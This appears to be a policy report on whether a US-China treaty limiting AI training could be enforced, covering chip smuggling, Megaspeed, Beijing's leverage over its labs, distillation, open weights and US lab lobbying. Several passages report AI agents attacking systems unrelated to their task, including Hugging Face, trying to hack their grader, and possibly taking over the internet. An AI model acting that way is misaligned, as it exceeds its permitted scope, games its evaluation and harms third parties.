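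In May 2026 the US government began to close the remaining gaps in its chip export controls. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. Chinese companies could still rent access to chips from other companies until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to data centres.

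The government released the new rule on 16 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to American-owned companies if the sender reports them. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

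The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show people. This exemption could be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develop AI models. To apply it, a data centre operator has to know what the rented chips are doing, much as an inspector has to establish what a fermentor is being used for. Weighing a listed chemical is a less similar task.

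The rule came into force at an awkward time, on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports no breakthrough there on chip controls. Unusually, the Commerce Department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and linked its release to the Nvidia scandal.

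### How many chips do smugglers move?

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, used public evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because the range is so wide, it is useful mainly for comparison. The 750,000 H200s that the US government was willing to license would be more than five times the middle estimate, so its licensing decisions may matter more than smuggling.

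The Financial Times has narrower but more solid evidence, drawn from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. It found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. This method can't establish the total, because it misses deals that left no documents or willing witnesses.

Court cases show how smuggling works. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself. Prosecutors allege that a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, many of them for customers in China, and that the group set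 out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The Department of Justice (2026) counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, and says the chips involved were worth billions of dollars.

The Commerce Department had too few inspectors. The Center for a New American Security found that it had only one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia. Norway had six export control officials in the 1980s, and they still missed Kongsberg's sales for years.

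### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, bought large quantities of Nvidia's chips, put them in data centres in South-East Asia and rented computing power to Chinese companies. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Some of the chips allegedly went to China, which would have been illegal, although renting them out from Malaysia would generally have been legal.

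According to a timeline the Justice and Commerce departments published on 17 November 2026, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Also in June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation.

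None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the company denies doing so. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. Some American officials suspect the former chief executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

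In late November, the Commerce Department added seven companies to its Entity List, including three with Megaspeed in their names. Exporters now need a licence to sell them anything covered by American export rules, and should expect to be refused. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

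That was seventeen months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If Trump's suggestion is accurate, the government may have put off restricting a suspected smuggler for diplomatic reasons.

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before shipping to a particular customer by sending it an "is informed" letter. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports Nvidia's defence that it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and blocked the company voluntarily. Congress has asked for the department's letters, which should show whether Nvidia is right. But Nvidia acted only a month after investigators had asked for its records, so it had at least a strong hint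 that it should stop.

### What Huang told Congress

Huang resigned on 12 November, during scrutiny of his links to Megaspeed's former chief executive, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month after Trump intervened. On 1 December he answered questions under oath from two House committees for about eleven hours. In his opening statement he said that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". He also said he believed that Nvidia had complied with every export control law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

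The House Foreign Affairs Committee majority's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists things Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made and why it had stopped selling to the company. Huang said compliance was the job of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. The committees questioned Teter the next day, and Hanson reports that chairman Brian Mast said the two accounts did not match. Mast is a critic of Nvidia, but the committee has since released the full transcript of Huang's interview, so readers can check the majority's list against it.

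By the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang was claiming less. In his written statement, he said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, which could be true even if Megaspeed was diverting them. He also left out his earlier claim that Nvidia had always complied with the law, though he repeated it at the hearing. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he also told senators people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

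Chip smuggling happens, the government suspected Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. No one has proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China or that anyone at Nvidia knew.

Nvidia has promised to do more. Its board set up a committee on national security and export controls in November, and the company is expanding the use of Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect smuggled chips. Senators want answers from the government too, and their committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

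### Lawful redesign and illegal diversion

Nvidia's redesigns and the smuggling undermined the same policy, but they call for different remedies. The government could see the redesigned chips, since Nvidia advertised them, but it could not punish Nvidia because the chips were legal. It could only change the limit, which took eleven months for the A800 and more than a year for the H20.

A treaty with numerical limits on chips or training runs would have the same weakness. In the 1920s, naval architects designed cruisers of almost exactly the 10,000 tons that the Washington treaty allowed, and AI developers would likewise plan training runs to fall just under the limit. Two rival governments would also have to agree on every correction to the limits, so they would need a quick way to amend them or a general clause against designing around them.

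Diversion is much harder to detect. An exporter may honestly lose track of a chip after two or three resales, or may deliberately avoid finding out where it went. American law tries to prevent deliberate avoidance by treating it as knowledge, but avoidance is difficult to prove, particularly in a large company where the chief executive leaves the checks to somebody else.

Penalties are much larger than the token fine that Toshiba Machine paid. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, roughly twice the value of the shipments, for sending equipment through South Korea to a Chinese chipmaker without a licence. Nvidia made about 56 cents of profit on each dollar of sales in the year to January 2025. A company with that margin would expect to profit from an illegal sale unless it saw at least a 28 per cent chance of a fine of twice the value of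 the sale. A reseller makes less on each chip, so a smaller chance would deter it. But the reseller may be a shell company with no money to pay a fine, in which case the main deterrent is prison for the people behind it.

Nvidia has little to gain by leaving the United States, because American rules would still cover its chips. Its customers can much more easily put their data centres abroad. The November rule still applies to those data centres, but it relies on operators in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil to find out who is really renting the chips, and on their governments to take this seriously.

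Enforcement has depended most on politics. The US government reversed the H20 ban within months, took a share of the revenue, and tightened its rules on Megaspeed and remote computing only after a scandal made further delay more embarrassing than acting. A treaty with China would remove some of this political difficulty, because Beijing would be asking for enforcement instead of resenting it. But Nvidia's opposition would probably grow, because the export controls threatened about 13 per cent of its sales in the year to January 2025, while a limit on training could reduce demand for its chips in every country, including the United States.

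## China and its AI labs

In 2026 Washington cleared Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Chinese customs kept the chips out. Chinese developers were short of computing power, so this is good evidence that Beijing can make them give up something valuable. A treaty would require more, because Beijing would have to stop its labs from training better models, which it has urged them to do for years.

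### How Beijing controls its labs

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which AI services the Chinese public may use. Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the public, and several hundred models were on the register by 2025. The CAC also polices data leaving the country and can order a product withdrawn without going to court, as Stan explains in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026). But a lab doesn't have to register a model it trains for research or its own use, so a forbidden training run would not show up on the register.

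The CAC used its powers in September 2026, after Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of secretly passing their customers' questions to its model Claude and collecting the answers. The regulator summoned all seven and began investigating two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Officials feared that Chinese military, police and business data had reached an American company, and they visited the labs' offices and questioned executives, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a summary of Western reports by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. By 22 September, twelve days after Anthropic's report, the CAC had not decided on any penalty. It responded quickly, but a foreign competitor's report prompted it, so either it had not noticed what the labs were doing or it had not minded until the details became public.

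Beijing can also refuse to let technology leave the country. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave it a veto over any sale of TikTok that included the algorithm.

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had to get approval before going abroad, as the country's nuclear scientists already did. Officials have since extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays, according to 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* ("Ever wider controls"). New rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says outsiders will learn how widely Beijing applies these rules only when it uses them (*China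 imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, AFP in The New Indian Express, 2026).

Travel limits help with the third condition, that leaving should bring no benefit, because researchers who cannot go abroad cannot take their knowledge to a foreign lab. The limits may also make people leave sooner. Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or emigrate, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) ("Fearing a leak of technology").

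State investment gives officials a say in some companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2025 investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.AI. DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund's profits, but its researchers need the same permission to travel, so ownership is probably not Beijing's most important source of control.

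Pressure on executives can be much more abrupt. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. The regulators summoned him nine days later, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have raised more than $30 billion. Officials cited changes in regulation for the suspension. Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months, and other founders could see his treatment as a warning.

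### What weakens that control

Beijing relies on local officials, whose careers depend partly on economic growth, to enforce many national policies. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air quality monitors to improve the readings. Local governments in the industrial province of Hebei under-reported pollution in the same period, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI developer may be a city's most famous company, and a city that owns shares in it would lose money if regulators stopped it from training models. Poorer provinces such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also compete to host data centres, so they would have little reason to look closely at what the centres are used for.

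The national regulators have divided loyalties too. The seven agencies that jointly issued the 2023 rules include the planning agency and the ministries for science and industry, which are supposed to help AI companies grow. The CAC's first draft covered the development of AI models as well as their public use. The final version exempted models that a company does not offer to the public, and those are the models a treaty on training would most need to cover.

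Competition makes cheating more tempting. DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2024, and within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one model by 97 per cent. When customers can switch easily and margins are thin, a better model trained in secret could be worth a great deal.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation of technology companies swings between very lax and very harsh because officials follow signals from the top leadership. If she is right, officials would enforce a limit on AI training well while Xi Jinping cared about it, but might enforce it less once his attention moved elsewhere.

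### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can by itself carry out tasks such as market research or writing software. Its founders built the company in Wuhan and Beijing. After the March 2025 launch, Chinese state media celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek. That spring, an investment round led by the American firm Benchmark valued its parent company at about $500 million. A few months later, Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed most of its roughly 120 employees in China, as 宋 recounts in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (2026) ("Manus is independent, but missed the window for agents").

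On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus and that Manus would close its remaining operations in China. The price was about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January. In March officials called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources, cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a single sentence that gave no reasons.

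*China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, explains why Beijing used its 2021 rules on the security review of foreign investment. Export controls on technology and data would not have let it undo a change of ownership, and a competition case would have required evidence and a published decision. The 2021 rules let the commission cancel a deal quickly, even after it was completed, though it had never used them that way before. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which made the legal seat in Singapore irrelevant.

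Meta complied. From the start of June it shut Manus out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus became an independent company again on 1 September, with its founders back in charge. Tencent and other earlier investors bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) ("Manus formally resumes independent operation").

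Beijing had strong leverage. Manus's two founders were in China and could not leave. Meta also had a lot to lose from a quarrel, because it had earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, nine times what it paid for Manus. Singapore did not resist either. Its government said in July that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

Meta got its money back, but Manus lost eight months. 宋 points out that in that time the big model developers built agents into their own products, and Manus lost the head start that had made it valuable.

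In the model of two states and their companies, a government cannot penalize a company that has moved abroad. But Beijing reversed the sale of Manus even though the company had already moved its headquarters and core staff. The payoff from leaving, m, must therefore include what a government can do to people who come home or have family there, and to any foreign buyer with business in the country. The US government would find this hard to copy. It can block foreign purchases of American companies, and its export rules apply to chips and technology even after they go abroad, but it has no general power to stop engineers from leaving the country on the grounds that their work is strategically important.

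Manus is still an imperfect test of whether a frontier developer could escape a treaty. It built its product on other companies' models and did not need large data centres of its own, which made it unusually easy to move. Beijing also took no action for about five months after the move and acted only when an American company bought Manus. A lab that moved to Singapore to avoid a limit on training but remained Chinese-owned might get a milder response, especially if its models still benefited China.

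Other founders may respond by leaving earlier. TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein had already tried to use Singapore to escape pressure from Beijing or Washington, but neither succeeded, according to Fortune (2026). Beijing has much less to restrict if a founder starts the company abroad, before it has any Chinese staff or technology.

### Learning from a competitor's model

Distillation lets a lab benefit from another lab's research without stealing its code or weights. The lab sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning steps, the weaker model can learn those as well. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models, and neither offers its models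 in China.

Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges by the seven Chinese labs between December 2025 and August 2026. Alibaba accounted for about four fifths of them. DeepSeek made more than 12.1 million within 14 days, or about ten a second. Moonshot spread nearly 300,000 requests across 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to Stan. That averages fewer than six requests a day per account, about what an ordinary customer might send, which helps explain why distillation is hard to stop.

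The CAC's investigation concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, although Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest. This focus makes sense if the regulator was worried about Chinese users' data and not about Anthropic's losses. The investigation is not evidence that Beijing wants to end distillation.

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and believe it made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

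The agencies also judge that the companies probably acted "with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than acting under its direction. Under the general rules of state responsibility, awareness alone would not make the companies' conduct an act of the Chinese state, though an American official who already distrusts Beijing may not care about the difference.

The day after the advisory, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said China's progress in AI was a result of self-reliance and open cooperation, and urged the United States to stop making false accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar charges earlier in the year, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. The American agencies call the technique itself legitimate and useful in research, but object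 to the fake accounts, the broken terms of use and the scale.

The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The American agencies believe it is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which would mean that this progress owes much less to self-reliance than Mao claimed. Both accounts are probably exaggerated. A lab still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build a model that can learn from another model's answers, and DeepSeek has published efficient training methods of its own. Measuring distillation's share precisely would require training the same model again without those answers.

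Even a modest contribution from distillation would matter to a treaty. If American developers paused training but kept selling their existing models, Chinese labs could continue to train on those models' outputs. In Gan's illustrative model of a pause, the agreement would be unsustainable from the first day if distillation cut a secret programme's initial catch-up time by 43 per cent.

American companies would at least be eager to report violations. Du Pont kept quiet about German powder exports in the 1920s because it valued its business relations with the companies involved, whereas Anthropic is losing potential customers to the labs it accuses. That gives Anthropic a reason to look hard for violations, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

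### Why no treaty can recall open weights

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. After that, they no longer control who uses the models and cannot switch them off, as they could if the models ran only on their own servers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Huawei added R1 to their products within days to weeks.

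A later treaty could order those five companies to stop offering the model, but even if both governments wanted to recall it, they would have no way to retrieve the copies on private drives, including those in countries that had not signed. Many users also retrain open models for their own purposes. This changes the weights, so an inspector looking for files identical to the original would miss the retrained copies.

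Some users would also have a good reason to refuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

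Anyone with enough chips can keep using the best open models available when a treaty takes effect, so those models set a minimum level of capability. They are only some months behind the leading models, and the minimum rises with each release. A treaty could still cover future releases, and Beijing could probably stop those by instructing a handful of labs. So far it has encouraged them, because free models win China users and goodwill abroad.

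### Would China let its own companies cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think any AI treaty would bind only the United States. They argue that American companies would more or less comply because American courts and agencies enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. They think Beijing favours AI arms control both for this reason and because China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, and recommend that Washington deny China chips and other technology instead.

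Being behind the United States would not by itself make a treaty attractive to China. If both countries obeyed a limit on training, the United States would keep its lead. China gains from slowing the United States only if its own labs keep advancing, so the treaty's appeal to China depends on whether China would cheat and whether anyone would notice.

Beijing's power over its labs makes it easier both to prevent cheating and to organise it. Beijing can impose ruinous penalties and make leaving unpleasant, and lobbying threatens it much less than it threatens an American president. If it wanted the treaty to work, it could probably do better than Washington on the last three of the four conditions. It is less clear that it could detect breaches, given the local officials and the exemption for unreleased models. Dodge and Hochberg, however, object that Beijing would not want to look for breaches.

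Specialists on China offer some reason to think Beijing might enforce a limit on its AI companies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has traced how it imposed binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots between 2021 and 2023, though no treaty required them. Those rules protected the Party's control over information, so they are evidence that the Party restrains companies when it sees a danger to itself. Xi said in September 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. If he believes that a more capable model could threaten the Party, Beijing has its own reason to enforce a limit. If he was only being diplomatic, Dodge and Hochberg are probably right about what would follow.

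Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples suggest that detection matters more than a country's legal system. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme in breach of a treaty with no inspectors, but it had far less room to cheat on limits for missile launchers, which American satellites could count. They acknowledge, however, that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and chose not to act.

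Detection is the weakest part of their argument. In a section they say Claude largely wrote, they argue that computing power, weights and talent cannot be inspected or capped. Yet they also want the US government to control chips already in circulation and access to cloud computing. A government that could do that would know a good deal about how much computing power China has. It would know less as Huawei made more of China's chips, and verification would then depend on inspectors inside Chinese data centres. China already admits international inspectors to some civil nuclear plants and to its chemical industry, but neither is as secret or as commercially valuable as a frontier lab.

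American compliance is also less automatic than they suggest. The United States was in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention by 1999 because Congress had been slow to pass the necessary law, and Nvidia designed one chip after another to fit just under the export limits. The more convincing difference between the two countries is how long each could keep a violation secret. Anonymous insiders took only months to reveal that the NSA had requested a pause in cryptography research, and an American president who secretly let a lab break a treaty would have to worry about employees, courts, Congress and the press. Chinese officials have less to worry about, although foreign reporters did learn of the exit bans on Manus's founders and the visits to DeepSeek's offices.

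Beijing would also find it harder to blame a company for a breach. In the earlier example, a breach made a rival more suspicious of a government if its companies rarely misbehaved than if they often did. After what happened to Ant and Manus, few people in Washington would believe that Alibaba had trained a forbidden model without permission. They could be wrong, because a local government might have helped Alibaba hide it. To persuade them, Beijing would have to punish the company openly and let inspectors confirm that the training had stopped, both before the United States resumed its own training.

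## The United States and its AI labs: lobbying, pacing and the 2026 accord

Unlike Chinese developers, who seldom oppose Beijing in public, American ones threaten to leave, fund election campaigns and sue the government. For years most of them used these freedoms to block binding rules, but in 2026 the heads of the largest labs began asking for slower development. The president, who had said the same day that he would never stifle the technology, gave them an accord without penalties.

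### Threats to leave and the argument from China

In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The threat was weak because the Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based, so OpenAI could have escaped it only by giving up its European customers. OpenAI had more success with quieter lobbying. In 2022 it had asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final law did not do so.

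California had a similar argument over SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and let the state sue them over a catastrophe. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that companies might leave California. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business there, so companies would gain nothing by moving. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic, after winning amendments, told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

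Companies have also argued that rules would help China win. In March 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas by asking for protection from the growing number of state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. It warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and Americans did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Anthropic's submission also cited China, but to support tighter chip export controls and government testing of models.

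In the model, the argument about competition with China raises L, the political cost of enforcement. A treaty that really bound Chinese developers would greatly weaken that argument, so an international limit could be easier to defend in the United States than a purely American one.

### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. By February 2026 Meta was preparing to spend another $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour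 AI safeguards.

The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. AI executives and investors were among the committee's largest individual donors in 2025.

Nine months before the midterm elections, Leading the Future and Meta had lined up $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. That is only about 0.3 per cent of the $60 billion that the six companies in the earlier example could justify spending on lobbying. The companies would probably spend far more if a treaty threatened their next models, though they would not all spend it on the same side.

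### The Pentagon punishes Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

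Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again, but the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

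The dispute shows that a determined administration will hurt a leading lab and accept the political trouble, as the fourth condition requires. However, the lab it punished wanted more restraint than the government did, and a judge halted part of the punishment within a month. A lab that broke a treaty could also go to court, and a rival government might conclude from a long delay that Washington had never meant to punish anyone. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the penalties into law before the treaty took effect.

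Other labs may also have learned from the designation that setting limits on their own products can be expensive. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how quickly a competitor can replace a company that refuses.

### A voluntary review and a letter from the staff

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

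OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to a framework for these reviews at the White House in early August. According to Fortune (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and smaller labs were unhappy. They had reason to be, since they had not seen the rules their largest competitors had agreed to.

The reviews may have been more binding in practice than the order suggests, because according to VandeHei the administration rejected or pulled back unreleased models. But a foreign government could hardly rely on unpublished rules that the next officials might apply differently.

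In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked for something more ambitious by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them.

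The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It explained that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

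These employees resemble the minorities that Putnam found at the Bonn summit, who already wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding. Their employers would also find them unusually hard to replace. But they signed the letter in a personal capacity, and it did not commit their companies to anything.

### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought proposals to slow AI made no sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, now that it was helping to build its successors. His other reason was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

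In that incident a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them to make models safer.

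Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

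Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Altman replied the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed about pacing and said of the evaluators that "we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a slower pace. None of them named a speed, a date or a penalty for breaking the promise.

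The proposal for evaluators is the most useful part for a treaty. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would see training as it happened, whereas the June order covered models that were nearly ready for release. But an evaluator under an agreement with a company can report only what the agreement allows. A treaty would have to guarantee that reports of a breach reached the government, and probably that some reached the rival government too.

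### Why rivals who want restraint still need the state

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering, and AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay.

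Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Racing is better for each lab whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to slow down together. An expected penalty of more than 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other lab does. If each lab were sure that the other would slow down, an expected penalty of just over 2 would be enough.

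In this example, assurance alone does not help. A lab that knew its rival was slowing down would still race, because racing would be worth 10 and slowing down only 8. If racing while its rival slowed down were worth only 7, perhaps because the lab's leaders feared losing control of their own model, each lab would prefer to slow down as long as the other did too. Evaluators could then solve the problem by showing each lab what the other was doing.

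It is hard to know which example is closer to the truth. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for the more hopeful one at intermediate levels of risk, but in Gan's model a pledge by three labs fails because each gains by speeding up again. The leaders' public statements are consistent with both examples. A law with large enough penalties would work in either case, so a government does not need to find out what the leaders want.

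The labs could in principle write penalties into a private contract, but an agreement between competitors to slow down is very risky under American competition law, and a court will not enforce an illegal agreement. The contract also would not bind Chinese developers or new companies, which could overtake the labs that signed it.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The plaintiffs want three times their damages, a jury trial and an injunction.

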